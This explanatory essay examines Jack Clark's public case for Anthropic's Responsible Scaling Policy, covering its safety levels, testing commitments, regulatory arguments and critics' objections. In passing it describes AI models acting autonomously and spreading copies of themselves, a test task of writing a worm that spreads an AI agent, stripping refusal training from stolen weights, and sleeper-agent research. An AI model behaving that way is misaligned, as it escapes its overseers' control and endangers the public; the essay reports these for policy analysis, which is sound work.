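# Jack Clark's public defense of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

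## What the policy promised in 2023, and Clark's part in presenting it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's AI models. Anthropic released the first version on 19 September 2023. It was the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI. Other developers of highly capable models have since written their own, and these policies are generally called frontier safety frameworks. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, ran its policy work at the time. He has argued that a voluntary policy of this sort can serve as a model for other companies and as a first draft of regulation.

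Clark left his job as a journalist at Bloomberg in August 2016 to work on AI, telling his colleague Joe Weisenthal that "AI is more important than anything else". Weisenthal read the message out ten years later on the podcast Odd Lots, in an episode available as The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. After Bloomberg, Clark became policy director at OpenAI, as Tyler Cowen says when introducing him in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025). He helped to found Anthropic in 2021 and was still its head of policy in June 2025. Since 2026 he has been head of public benefit and has led the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house research group on AI's effects on society and the economy.

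### Where the policy came from

The idea for the policy predates the document by most of a year. In *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation among the founders that Anthropic released, one founder recalls first discussing the idea with Paul Christiano in late 2022. The transcript doesn't name the speakers, but another founder credits "Dario and Paul", among others, with the big ideas, so the founder recalling the discussion is almost certainly Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had founded the Alignment Research Center, whose ARC Evals team tested models for dangerous abilities.

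The two men started with the idea of a single cap, a fixed point at which a company would stop making its models more capable until researchers had solved certain safety problems. This soon seemed odd to them, since someone would have to lift the cap again. They moved to a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and stricter safeguards than the last.

Amodei worried that other companies would be less likely to adopt a scheme that came from a competitor, so Christiano designed it as a third party. Anthropic wrote many drafts of its own version and, as Amodei remembers it, announced that version within a month or two of Christiano announcing the concept. The sequence is slightly unclear, because in version 1.0 Anthropic (2023) still described the ARC Evals scheme as "being developed", while its launch post credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. Christiano also had a tie to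 Anthropic, as one of the five initial trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company's board had to consult before changing the policy.

### What version 1.0 required

Anthropic limited the policy to catastrophes, which it defined as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. It left misinformation, bias and similar harms to other work. The policy addressed two ways a catastrophe could happen. People might misuse a model, for instance to make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, or a model might act on its own, spreading copies of itself and behaving in ways that neither its designers nor its users intended.

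The policy centers on a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Strictly, a level is a set of safeguards, though people also use the term for a model that needs them. Each level has one set of measures for possessing a model and another for letting anyone use it. The first set mostly protects the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without the company's controls.

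| Level | What the model can do | Measures for holding it | Measures for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Poses no risk of catastrophe (a chess program, a 2018 language model) | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Published model descriptions, rules of use, training to refuse harmful requests |
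| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that makes theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states | Experts try and fail to extract dangerous help; automated detection of misuse |
| ASL-4 and up | Left undefined | To follow before Anthropic trains an ASL-3 model | To follow before Anthropic trains an ASL-3 model |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. It left the upper levels undefined because nobody had yet built the systems they would apply to, and called the approach "building the airplane while flying it".

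A promise like this is usually called an if-then commitment. If a model shows a given ability, given safeguards must be in place before work or release continues. This depends on someone detecting the ability in time. Anthropic committed to testing a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and also every three months to catch gains from later fine-tuning and new tools. Effective compute is roughly the computation that a model of a given quality would have needed without any improvement in training methods, so it rises with better algorithms as well as with more chips.

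Anthropic aimed for its tests to trigger a warning while a model was still about a factor of six in effective compute short of real danger. In the worst case, a model that narrowly missed the trigger at one test could grow fourfold before the next, leaving a factor of 1.5 while the testers did their work. That margin holds only if the triggers are where Anthropic meant them to be, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could put an upper limit on what a model might turn out to be able to do.

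The best-known promise that followed from the ladder was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to scale outran its ability to meet the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and stressed that the company was adopting the protocols unilaterally. Anthropic also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its message to customers in the launch post was softer, assuring them that the policy would not disrupt its products and comparing it to safety testing of cars and aircraft before sale. Version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk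 acceptable.

Anthropic could amend any of this. The board of directors had to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could not veto changes but had the formal power to elect directors, eventually a majority of them. The company also had to write a change into the public document before acting on it. It expected most revisions to be small, but it reserved the right to make a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

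People later disputed how much room that left. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the company's record in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Version 1.0 plainly allows revisions, but the warning about other developers is much harder to find there, because the emergency clause concerns a "clearly bad actor" on the brink of disaster. That is different from ordinary competition, which is far more common and which an executive cited when Anthropic dropped the pause pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

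### An example: help with biological weapons

Suppose Anthropic is training a successor to Claude 2 under version 1.0 of the policy, and effective compute has risen fourfold since the last tests. Training may continue while testers check, among other things, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

A model counts as ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow. A model that declines every question about pathogens can still meet this standard, because Anthropic judged that a thief could almost certainly remove its training to refuse for less than 1% of what the model cost to train. Testers therefore have to measure what the model knows and could do without that training.

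Version 1.0 did not specify what biology test result would trigger ASL-3. Anthropic was still developing those tests with biosecurity experts and did not publish them. The policy described only the procedure: work out who might attack and how, decide which new abilities would raise the risk to an unacceptable level, then find something measurable that gives early warning of those abilities. Anthropic said it was tackling this danger first, but an outsider could not have checked in September 2023 whether a given result should trigger ASL-3. The policy was far more exact about autonomy. It listed five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours, including writing a simple worm that spreads a language-model agent across poorly protected machines. A model passed a task by succeeding once in ten tries, and met the threshold by passing half the tasks.

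If the model does trigger it and the ASL-3 security measures are ready, Anthropic switches them on and continues training. By then it must also have defined ASL-4 and worked out how to spot the first signs of it.

If the security is not ready, training stops and the staff analyze how dangerous the model is. If they conclude that the test was too cautious and the model is nowhere near the danger level, they write a better test, the board approves the revised policy, and training resumes. If the model is close to the danger level, training stays paused until the missing safeguards exist. If the model has already passed that level, Anthropic locks down the weights immediately, and the chief executive and the head of information security meet with others to decide whether to delete them.

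The policy sets separate conditions for release. World-class experts must spend at least many dozens of hours on each topic trying to get seriously useful weapons help from the model, with the same refusals and filters customers would face, and they must fail. Anthropic must also run automated detection of misuse, ensure that records of inputs and outputs are kept for at least 30 days, and promptly fix any newly found way around the safeguards. If the experts succeed, Anthropic may not release the model to the public, however well its weights are guarded. The policy does allow exceptions for vetted users, such as a cancer researcher who might get access to biology abilities withheld from the public.

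Testers can miss things, so the policy also covered models already on sale. If Anthropic discovered that one of them could pass the ASL-3 tests, it would stop supplying new customers and look for serious risks among the existing ones. Because of the buffer, Anthropic expected that it would usually not have to withdraw the model. In an emergency, it planned to add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers.

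The policy left each decision to Anthropic's own staff or board. A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, had to report to the board and the Trust every quarter and point out any shortcomings. The policy mentioned external audits only in the company's early guesses about ASL-4.

### What Clark himself has put on record

The launch post and the statement to the British government are unsigned, and neither names Clark. He led policy when Anthropic issued them and may well have had a hand in both. Colleagues did much of the public explaining. Anthropic's chief executive presented the policy to governments in a speech that the company shared as *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. Nick Joseph defended it at length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast.

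Clark's defense of the policy is scattered over congressional testimony, interviews, his newsletter Import AI, posts online and the founders' conversation. It is thinnest in the testimony, where one might expect a head of policy to explain it in full. Clark (2022), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, urged a Senate committee to build up infrastructure for testing AI, a year before the policy existed. On 6 February 2024, four and a half months after the policy was published, Clark (2024), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, addressed the House Science Committee on public research computing and did not mention the RSP. He estimated that the cost of training a leading model had risen from $1–5 million in 2020 to $50–100 million in 2022 and 2023, and he asked Congress to fund a National AI Research Resource so that universities could keep up. He said that, in Anthropic's view, the systems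 of the day posed no catastrophic risk, and he hoped the new resource might become a "legitimate third-party" for assessing safety.

He came closer on 25 June 2025, before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In an addendum to *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), he complained that the Chinese company DeepSeek, unlike every leading US lab, had published no policy requiring it to test its models for worrying behavior and add guardrails. His complaint implied that a responsible developer should have such a policy, which is part of the case for them. Still, he did not name Anthropic's own policy or describe its contents.

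The interviews have a similar gap. On Odd Lots in June 2026, Clark said the world needs the option to slow AI development, or in extreme circumstances pause it. He also backed third-party testing, but the RSP never came up. He told BBC Newsnight, in an interview reposted by MyJoyOnline, that the industry has a gas pedal and no brake pedal, and he looked to new regulation to supply the brake.

The founders' conversation is a more promising source, but it is harder to use because the transcript doesn't name the speakers. One speaker describes explaining the RSP to senators, and a similar remark describes working with policymakers on Anthropic's tests. Both remarks are probably Clark's, since they fit his job better than any other participant's.

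## Clark's case for a voluntary policy as a model for companies and lawmakers

On 18 July 2023, two months before Anthropic released the RSP, Clark briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI. His main message was that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private sector actors". He argued that governments had to build their own expertise and make the development of powerful systems a shared effort across society. *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023) contains the speech and a short preface. He did not mention the RSP in either, though Amodei and Christiano had been discussing the idea since late 2022. To be consistent with the speech, Clark could present a policy that a company writes for itself only as a first step, because the company is one of the actors he did not want left in sole charge.

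Clark gave the Council three reasons for concern. The first was misuse, since a system that helps people understand biology may also help someone build a biological weapon. The second was that developers don't understand their own systems well. He compared them to people building engines without knowing the science of combustion, and warned that a model could show problems after release that nobody had seen in the laboratory. The third was that only a narrow group of companies was building these systems. He asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of labor that companies can sell at the speed of a computer, and that gets cheaper and more capable over time. Whoever sells it gains political influence. In the preface he wrote that if society solved safety but left this power concentrated, the resulting instability might make the achievement worth little. The RSP deals with catastrophic misuse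 and with models acting on their own, so even perfect compliance would not address his concern about concentrated power.

Clark's practical proposal was to develop better ways of testing AI systems. He said there were no standards in 2023 for testing the most capable systems for discrimination, misuse or safety, which made it hard for governments to write rules that hold developers accountable and gave companies an information advantage in dealing with governments. The EU, China, the United States and Britain were all planning policies that relied on testing in some form, so better methods would help all of them. If such methods weren't developed, he expected regulation to fail and saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

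### What a company policy adds

Clark appears to make his most direct arguments for the RSP in the founders' conversation that Anthropic released in December 2024. The moderator is Clark, since he recalls trying to interview Amodei as a journalist in 2015. The remark about using Anthropic's tests in policy work is very likely his too, because the speaker ends by asking a colleague how the RSP has affected them, as a moderator would.

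This speaker said safety had been "a really abstract concept" in policy discussions and became easier to discuss once he could point to "an eval which changes whether we deploy the model or not". Policymakers and experts in national security or in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons could then help Anthropic calibrate the test. He thought they would not have helped otherwise, and that a specific test made them much keener to get it right.

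A biosecurity official who hears that AI might be dangerous can do little except agree or disagree. If Anthropic shows the official a set of laboratory questions and explains that a release depends on the results, the official can object that the questions are too easy, or that they miss the step where amateurs usually fail. The test can hold back a harmless product if it is too strict, or let a dangerous one out if it is too lax.

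Clark later told Congress that Anthropic needs this help. In *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), his written answers to a House committee, he said that the company's national security expertise is limited compared with the federal government's and called it vital for the government to develop tests that people broadly accept as legitimate. Under an August 2024 agreement, a federal body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could test Anthropic's models before and after release. But in his June 2025 testimony, Clark stressed that Anthropic kept "full autonomy" over when and whether to release them.

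The testimony also includes an example of what testing can add to a debate. Anthropic had asked an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 model and two Claude 4 models 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. R1 refused four of them, while the Claude models refused 13 and 12. On a separate set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, R1 scored about 22 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. The American model was therefore much more capable at this dangerous work, and the case for trusting it rested on its safeguards. Representative Haley Stevens later said to Clark that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests. His written answer repeated the counts, which show that the Claude models refused about half the questions.

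Clark also wanted to keep the tests out of general circulation so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. That is sensible, but it means the public can't check the results and has to rely on whoever runs the tests. In the testimony, he also cited Anthropic research on "sleeper agents", which indicated that some risks are difficult to test for. He concluded from this that there is "a need for trust in AI model developers", a considerable concession from someone who had warned the Security Council about private power.

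In the founders' conversation, one founder, probably Clark, also recalled telling senators that Anthropic had measures to make its models safe and hard to steal. His colleagues had spent thousands of hours on the RSP, but the senators found this completely normal and asked, "Are you telling me not everyone does this?" Another founder said the goal had been to make the policy "boring and normal", like a financial audit.

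Clark had used the same word in January 2024, when he told Axios that industry and government should make AI "boring" through uniform testing and regulation of the kind other industries have. This appeals to lawmakers because they can support it without taking a view on superintelligence. A senator who thinks warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated can still agree that a company should test a product and guard it against theft. Clark also called regulation "essential" and gave Axios a commercial reason for it: one bad accident or misuse could set the whole industry back decades.

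By 2025, Clark was presenting to Congress as a minimum standard the kind of framework that had been a novelty from a single company in 2023. In his written answers, he again criticized DeepSeek, a foreign competitor, for lacking such a policy, and this time he called such commitments "the basics of responsible model development and deployment".

### The race to the top

A third argument in the conversation is about markets. One founder said that the more successful Anthropic becomes, the more reason others have to copy whatever made it successful. If its safety work is part of that success, competitors will have to compete on safety too: "we'll build seat belts and everyone else can copy them". The speaker is probably Clark, because a colleague said shortly afterwards that "Jack" had already mentioned the point. The colleague added that customers care about safety.

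Amodei went further, arguing that a company that declines to build the technology proves nothing to its rivals, because it hasn't shown that anyone can build it safely and stay in business. He said a careful company that leads the market influences the others through regulation, the people who want to work there and sometimes its customers. Another founder added that a company that fails nobly for the sake of safety leaves the decisions to people who care less about it. This is how the founders explain why a company so worried about AI builds it.

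Clark and his colleagues thought the approach was already working. One of them said that the three most prominent AI companies all had a policy like the RSP within a few months of its release. Clark added that the Frontier Red Team, which tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, "got cloned almost immediately". A colleague reported that customers often said they had chosen Claude because it was safer.

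### From company policy to law

Even if every competitor copied the RSP, the result would still be a set of promises. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, gives the fullest account of how to move from those promises to legislation. It describes policies like the RSP, in its best-known line, as "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but as a prototype for it". Clark led policy at the time, but the text is unsigned, so the line can't be credited to him personally.

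Anthropic began using the RSP in Washington soon after releasing it. In *Jared Kaplan Statement*, Kaplan, another founder, cited the policy to the Senate as one product of research that Anthropic hoped would also help policymakers. In October 2024, after a year's experience with the policy, Anthropic wrote in a revised version that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", with "exportable" meaning that others should be able to adopt it.

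Anthropic said that running the policy had changed how the company worked. The RSP had committed it to build up security and testing before anything went wrong, rather than afterward as companies usually do, and several teams had to step up hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting the requirements. Staff also had to spell out how a catastrophe might happen, because vague fears don't help with planning a product. The work had produced much of what Anthropic needed to meet its other voluntary commitments, including those to the White House. The company concluded that a developer could comply with such a policy and remain competitive.

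This kind of experience is useful to legislators. Amodei has since described AI regulation in 2023 and 2024 as facing the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He also noted that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs. A company that tries a rule on itself first can learn which tests work and what they cost while mistakes are still easy to correct.

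Anthropic proposed that the law first require every developer of highly capable models to publish a policy like the RSP, with capability thresholds and matching safeguards, along with risk evaluations for each new generation of models. These statements would have to be verifiable. Anthropic also wanted the law to give companies a reason to write good policies. Regulators might list the dangers that a policy must address and leave the details to the company, or they might set standards directly. They could also compare policies and hold a company to account if its own fell obviously below the best practice of the others. Anthropic was unsure which mechanism would work best. It insisted only that the rules be flexible, simple and narrow, because it feared that burdensome or illogical requirements would discredit the whole effort to prevent catastrophes.

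Anthropic acknowledged that voluntary adoption would not be enough, because the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify any AI company's adherence" to its own policy. Publishing a policy would not fully solve this, since a company could announce very weak safeguards and keep to them. Anthropic expected society to demand more reassurance.

Anthropic also gave governments eighteen months to act, a period that ended in the spring of 2026, because AI was improving so quickly. In a year, the best score on a test of real software problems had risen from about 2% to 49%. On the hardest part of a test of graduate-level science, the top score had risen from 38.8% to 77.3%, close to the 81.2% that human experts scored. Anthropic judged that AI still gave someone seeking a chemical or biological weapon only a small advantage over using the internet, but that this advantage was growing rapidly. It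 preferred federal law but would accept state law as a backstop if Congress was too slow.

Clark's own statements take a similar position but emphasize different measures. In his written answers of September 2025, he referred the House committee to Anthropic's transparency proposals, and he said that the public and governments should be able to see what models can do. He asked Congress to make CAISI permanent by law and to strengthen export controls, but he did not ask it to require safety frameworks, even when explaining that DeepSeek had none.

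### Clark's doubts about heavy rules

One likely reason for this emphasis is an essay Clark published in his newsletter in June 2024, less than five months before the company called for regulation. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) looked back at GPT-2, a language model OpenAI built while he worked there. In 2019, OpenAI at first released only part of the model because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam.

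Clark found that every misuse on OpenAI's list had since happened, but mostly much later, with much better systems, and so far with less serious effects than he and his colleagues had expected. They had imagined what an "evil OpenAI" might do, although few organizations had comparable skills and money. Most of the harm came after companies had built interfaces that anyone could use. He concluded that people who understand a technology may well foresee its effects but are poor at judging their timing and severity, which is "a big problem" when they use such forecasts to justify present policy.

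Clark was even harsher about remedies. "Policy is a ratchet", he wrote, arguing that whatever powers a government takes today are the least it will have in the future. He increasingly disagreed with proposals for licenses to develop AI, rules that make it harder to release large open models, a worldwide shutdown, and new agencies that companies must satisfy before release. As a warning, he cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which seemed to have discouraged the building of reactors. He preferred a few ideas that would be good in any future, and the one he was still confident about was that governments should measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

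A voluntary if-then policy avoids much of what Clark complained about in the essay, though the essay is not about the RSP. Test results trigger the stricter safeguards, so nobody has to predict the year in which a model will become dangerous. Mistakes are also easy to correct, because the company can move a misplaced threshold without an act of Congress. Clark had said something similar to Axios that January, when he warned against designing "perfect, intricate regulatory regimes" while starting from close to zero.

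Clark wrote that if AI kept improving as he and his colleagues expected, "it may be necessary to take significant regulatory actions", though he doubted that anyone had properly assessed their cost. In a later issue of Import AI, he explained that he often expressed uncertainty in public about his policy positions, partly in reaction to people in AI policy who were more confident than their thinking justified.

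This is in some tension with an eighteen-month deadline. The two are compatible only if the law stays as light as Anthropic described, and even a light law needs someone with the power to check what companies publish. Clark kept to his preference when Stevens asked whether Congress should consider licensing for open models. He said the government should be able to test any leading model, open or closed, and did not address licensing.

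### What the argument depends on

The race to the top depends on competitors copying the parts of a safety policy that cost money. Markets clearly reward some kinds of safety. Even *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay critical of the idea, grants that customers get upset when models are unreliable and that this pushes companies to fix them. The customers in the founders' examples likewise wanted models that don't make things up and are hard to trick. But unlike a seat belt, which protects the person who buys the car, safeguards against a pandemic mostly protect people who have never bought anything from Anthropic, so customers have much less reason to pay for them. A competitor can copy the document in a few weeks and still be unwilling to pay for expensive security or delay a release.

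Clark's experience with GPT-2 complicates his case. He thought that OpenAI's caution had led other groups to build and release similar models, because they saw OpenAI break a norm and wanted to "prove us wrong". He suspected that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published the model. An Anthropic founder could reply that OpenAI was holding back a research result, whereas Anthropic means to show that caution can be profitable. That distinction is fair, but the argument then depends on Anthropic's commercial success and on competitors believing that safety contributed to it.

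A growing number of developers would also have to copy the policy. By Clark's rough estimate, a model like GPT-2 cost up to $100,000 to train in 2019 and at most $500 five years later. He wrote that "you cannot control a technology" that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade. If the cost of training models with dangerous abilities falls in the same way, a policy that binds only the leading companies gains some time, but others can then build the same models without any policy. Clark's preference for governments that can test anyone's model therefore makes good sense.

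The second requirement is that lawmakers act, and the senators' reaction doesn't show whether they will. A lawmaker who hears that a sensible precaution is normal may want to require it, or may conclude that the industry is already handling the problem. Clark clearly expects legislation eventually. In his BBC interview of June 2026, as MyJoyOnline reported it, he compared AI with the early oil industry, where regulation meant that people "didn't have to worry about the personalities of the people leading the companies". AI has no such law yet, so the personalities of its company leaders still matter a good deal.

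So the company has to keep to its policy in the meantime, and the RSP's two uses, as a prototype and as a promise, conflict. A prototype should change as its makers learn, but a promise is useful because it holds even when keeping it becomes difficult. The founders said that deciding on tests and thresholds was much harder than they had expected. When Anthropic loosens a requirement, it may have learned that the requirement was pointless, or it may be giving in to competition, and an outsider often can't tell which. In the Anthropic film, one founder advised the company to "make less promises and keep more of them", since trust matters more than any particular policy. Keeping promises gets harder the longer the other two conditions go unmet, because Anthropic has to pay for precautions that its rivals can skip.

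## The objection that nobody can enforce it, and Clark's replies

When Anthropic published the RSP in 2023, nobody outside the company could make it comply. Paul Christiano, who had helped devise this kind of policy, acknowledged this weakness in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He wrote that voluntary commitments were unlikely to reach every developer or to have adequate oversight, and that the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer.

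Competition makes this worse. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the RSP, defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause in AI development presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and that a good scaling policy specifies that condition. A commenter replied that a company pausing on its own faces "the exact same competitive pressures" that drive the race, which discourage it from pausing and then push it to lift any pause as early as possible. The commenter wanted developers to show an outside body that the next system was safe before they built it.

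Clark faced this objection on Odd Lots on 17 June 2026. Joe Weisenthal asked what would happen if one company decided to reach human-level AI first by spending nothing on safety. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, answered first. He said much of commerce depends on trust, so safe and capable models should sell well. But he admitted he hadn't worked out the payoffs, and that the industry could settle into more than one stable pattern. He hoped Anthropic's example would help companies coordinate on a good one.

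Clark was more confident. "I don't think this is that big of a trade-off," he said. He said that people can buy fast cars, safe cars, or cars that are both, and that Tesla makes a lot of money from "basically the fastest, safest car". He expected safety in AI to turn into reliability, trust and performance in the same way.

The car analogy has the same limit as the race to the top. The limit is clearest when a company pauses, because it then has nothing new to sell while its competitors do. Car makers also sell under safety laws that bind all of them. According to The Transcript Desk, Weisenthal was still wondering after the guests had gone whether buyers would prefer a company that got better acceleration by spending less on safety research.

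Three months later Clark came much closer to the critics' view, as NPR reported in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026). In a collective action problem, everyone might be better off if all acted, but nobody wants to bear the burden of acting alone. That is essentially the objection, so Clark concedes it when it comes to slowing down. His two statements are compatible if the car analogy covers everyday safety work and the later remark covers slowing down, though he doesn't seem to have drawn that distinction himself.

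Clark had already made it fairly clear in June that Anthropic would not step back by itself. When Tracy Alloway, the other host, asked whether the company might move toward cheaper and less sensitive models, he said that China was perhaps six to twelve months behind and that losing to it would mean giving up a huge share of the future global economy. He said Anthropic's duty was to explore the technology, and "we're not going to stop doing that".

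The option to pause that he defended in the same interview therefore belongs to "the world". He asked the hosts to imagine that each new system misbehaved a hundred times as often as the one before. If a model did something alarming once in a million trials, the model two generations later would do so once in a hundred. He said the world would then need both the information and the ability to stop, but added that nothing like this had happened. The example is only an illustration, but it is very different from a company halting its own training because a test in its own policy required it.

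Clark mostly agrees with his critics about who should do the enforcing. Weisenthal asked whether he would support a legal requirement that an outside laboratory, similar to a credit rating agency or an auditor, sign off on new models before release. Clark said Anthropic had recently proposed "something along those lines", with third-party testing of national-security and other properties. But he didn't say whether a bad result should block a release, and a body that only tests models and reports the results has much less power than one whose approval the company needs.

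### Rewriting the promise

A company can also comply with its policy by changing what the policy requires. The clearest statement of this objection is a LessWrong forum comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy & Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the launch announcement, which an Anthropic employee posted there. The commenter is almost certainly Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, because the comment cites the writer's own "earlier post" on why Anthropic probably wouldn't pause until it had sufficient safeguards, and Greenblatt had made a very similar argument in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025).

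Anthropic had announced that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The commenter thought this might be technically true but was misleading in practice. Anthropic could revise the policy to require weaker safeguards, so "pausing is only required until the policy is changed". The Long-Term Benefit Trust didn't reassure him either. It had appointed one of the five directors when it could have appointed three, and none of its three remaining trustees had technical expertise in AI.

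The critic thought the RSP had been an important step and that other companies' policies were worse. He also thought that if Anthropic really was the more responsible developer, it was probably better overall for it to continue than to pause. But he wanted candor, and suggested, among other things, that the leadership tell employees how likely Anthropic was to abandon its commitments if that was necessary to stay competitive.

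In a post dated 23 May 2025 in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, Greenblatt (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had weakened its ASL-3 security requirements about a week before announcing that it had put ASL-3 protections in place. He welcomed the protections, but wrote that quietly lowering the bar at the last minute "isn't how safety policies are supposed to work". Anthropic may have had a good technical reason for the change, but a company that finds a requirement unreasonable just before it has to meet it can expect suspicion. The policy's own changelog lists nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026, five of them from 2026.

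Soon after the launch, Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards, pointed out another loophole. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Campos (2023) objected to what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a developer race ahead because it fears that less careful companies will get there first. He argued that practically every company thinks of itself as one of the good ones. Some would say they had to be at the frontier to make AI safe, and others that they were preventing a concentration of power. His main target was the ARC Evals template, and he acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version of the clause.

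Clark does not appear to have answered the revision objection in public. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite that removed the pause pledge, answered it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He conceded that it had been easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus, and that the company was responsible for that impression. He defended the change because he felt some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. A critic responded in the comments that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

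The critic is right about the word, and Karnofsky's admission concedes most of the objection. A changeable policy can still be useful, because Anthropic has to publish each revision and people like Greenblatt can then criticize it. That discourages Anthropic from breaking a promise but doesn't prevent it. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause development when the policy didn't require it, which any company can do without a policy.

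Clark told Odd Lots that if Anthropic ever found a radically misaligned model, it would tell the world, and that it wanted to build enough credibility for the world to believe it. Too many disputes about whether Anthropic meant its promises would make such a warning harder to believe, so Clark has his own reason to care about the objection.

### How much risk is acceptable

Campos's more basic complaint was that Anthropic never stated how much risk it would accept. Before writing his critique, he had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, particularly nuclear power. Risk management in those industries starts with a risk tolerance, which sets how likely and how severe an accident may be. Managers then list everything that could go wrong, estimate the likelihood and damage of each, and keep making changes until the risk falls within the tolerance.

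The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, limits reactor designs to one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of operation. American utilities demand one in 100,000 years, and the best plants achieve about one in a million. These figures are theoretical, but an outsider can at least ask an operator to show the calculation.

The RSP's thresholds describe what a model can do, but not how much danger follows from it. In version 1.0, Anthropic judged that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world. Campos asked whether that meant a chance of one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and doubted that the staff could demonstrate anything below one in a thousand. He raised the same objection to a threshold from ARC Evals, which counts a model as dangerous once it lets most people with a life sciences degree develop a bioweapon about as effectively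 as specialists with doctorates. Without a stated tolerance for risk, there is no way to tell whether it would be acceptable if only a tenth of them could.

He also saw no systematic search for dangers nobody had thought of yet. At Fukushima several things failed at once, and at Chernobyl the engineers hadn't believed such an accident was possible.

Campos's numbers are much weaker than his argument. He informally polled forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew on the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, though no such system existed yet. Several gave answers above 1%, and the highest was 5%. He would probably reply that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had few accidents to learn from, and that they got better at estimating risk by practicing. He proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters and risk experts and publish the method. The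 panel would estimate, for instance, how likely each of several states was to steal an ASL-3 model in a given year.

The defenders of the policies had partial answers. Hubinger thought it mattered little which dangerous abilities a company tested for, because most of them probably rise together and any one would give warning of the rest. If he is right, Anthropic is less likely to be taken by surprise, but it still hasn't said how much risk it would tolerate. Christiano put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%", and estimated that a very good policy might cut the total risk tenfold. He also granted that people could reasonably complain that a company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible". The nuclear figures measure something different and aren't directly comparable with his, but a margin of "well over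 90%" would not be acceptable in reactor design.

Clark knew about this objection early. Campos published the piece five weeks after Anthropic released the RSP and thanked Clark for feedback on it, while noting that the people he thanked didn't necessarily endorse it. Clark has no known public reply to its argument about risk tolerance.

Clark has also addressed the related problem of who gets to judge what is alarming. Weisenthal asked him whether the public should trust the instincts of such an unusual group of researchers about what to disclose. Clark called them brilliant explorers but agreed that "you don't want only that class of people calling the shots" about what everyone else knows. He wanted the public and policymakers to have a say too, and added, "Eventually, disclosure should be required by law." When Alloway asked whether he was hiring more ordinary people, he described the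 Anthropic Institute's mix of economists, lawyers, social scientists and weapons experts.

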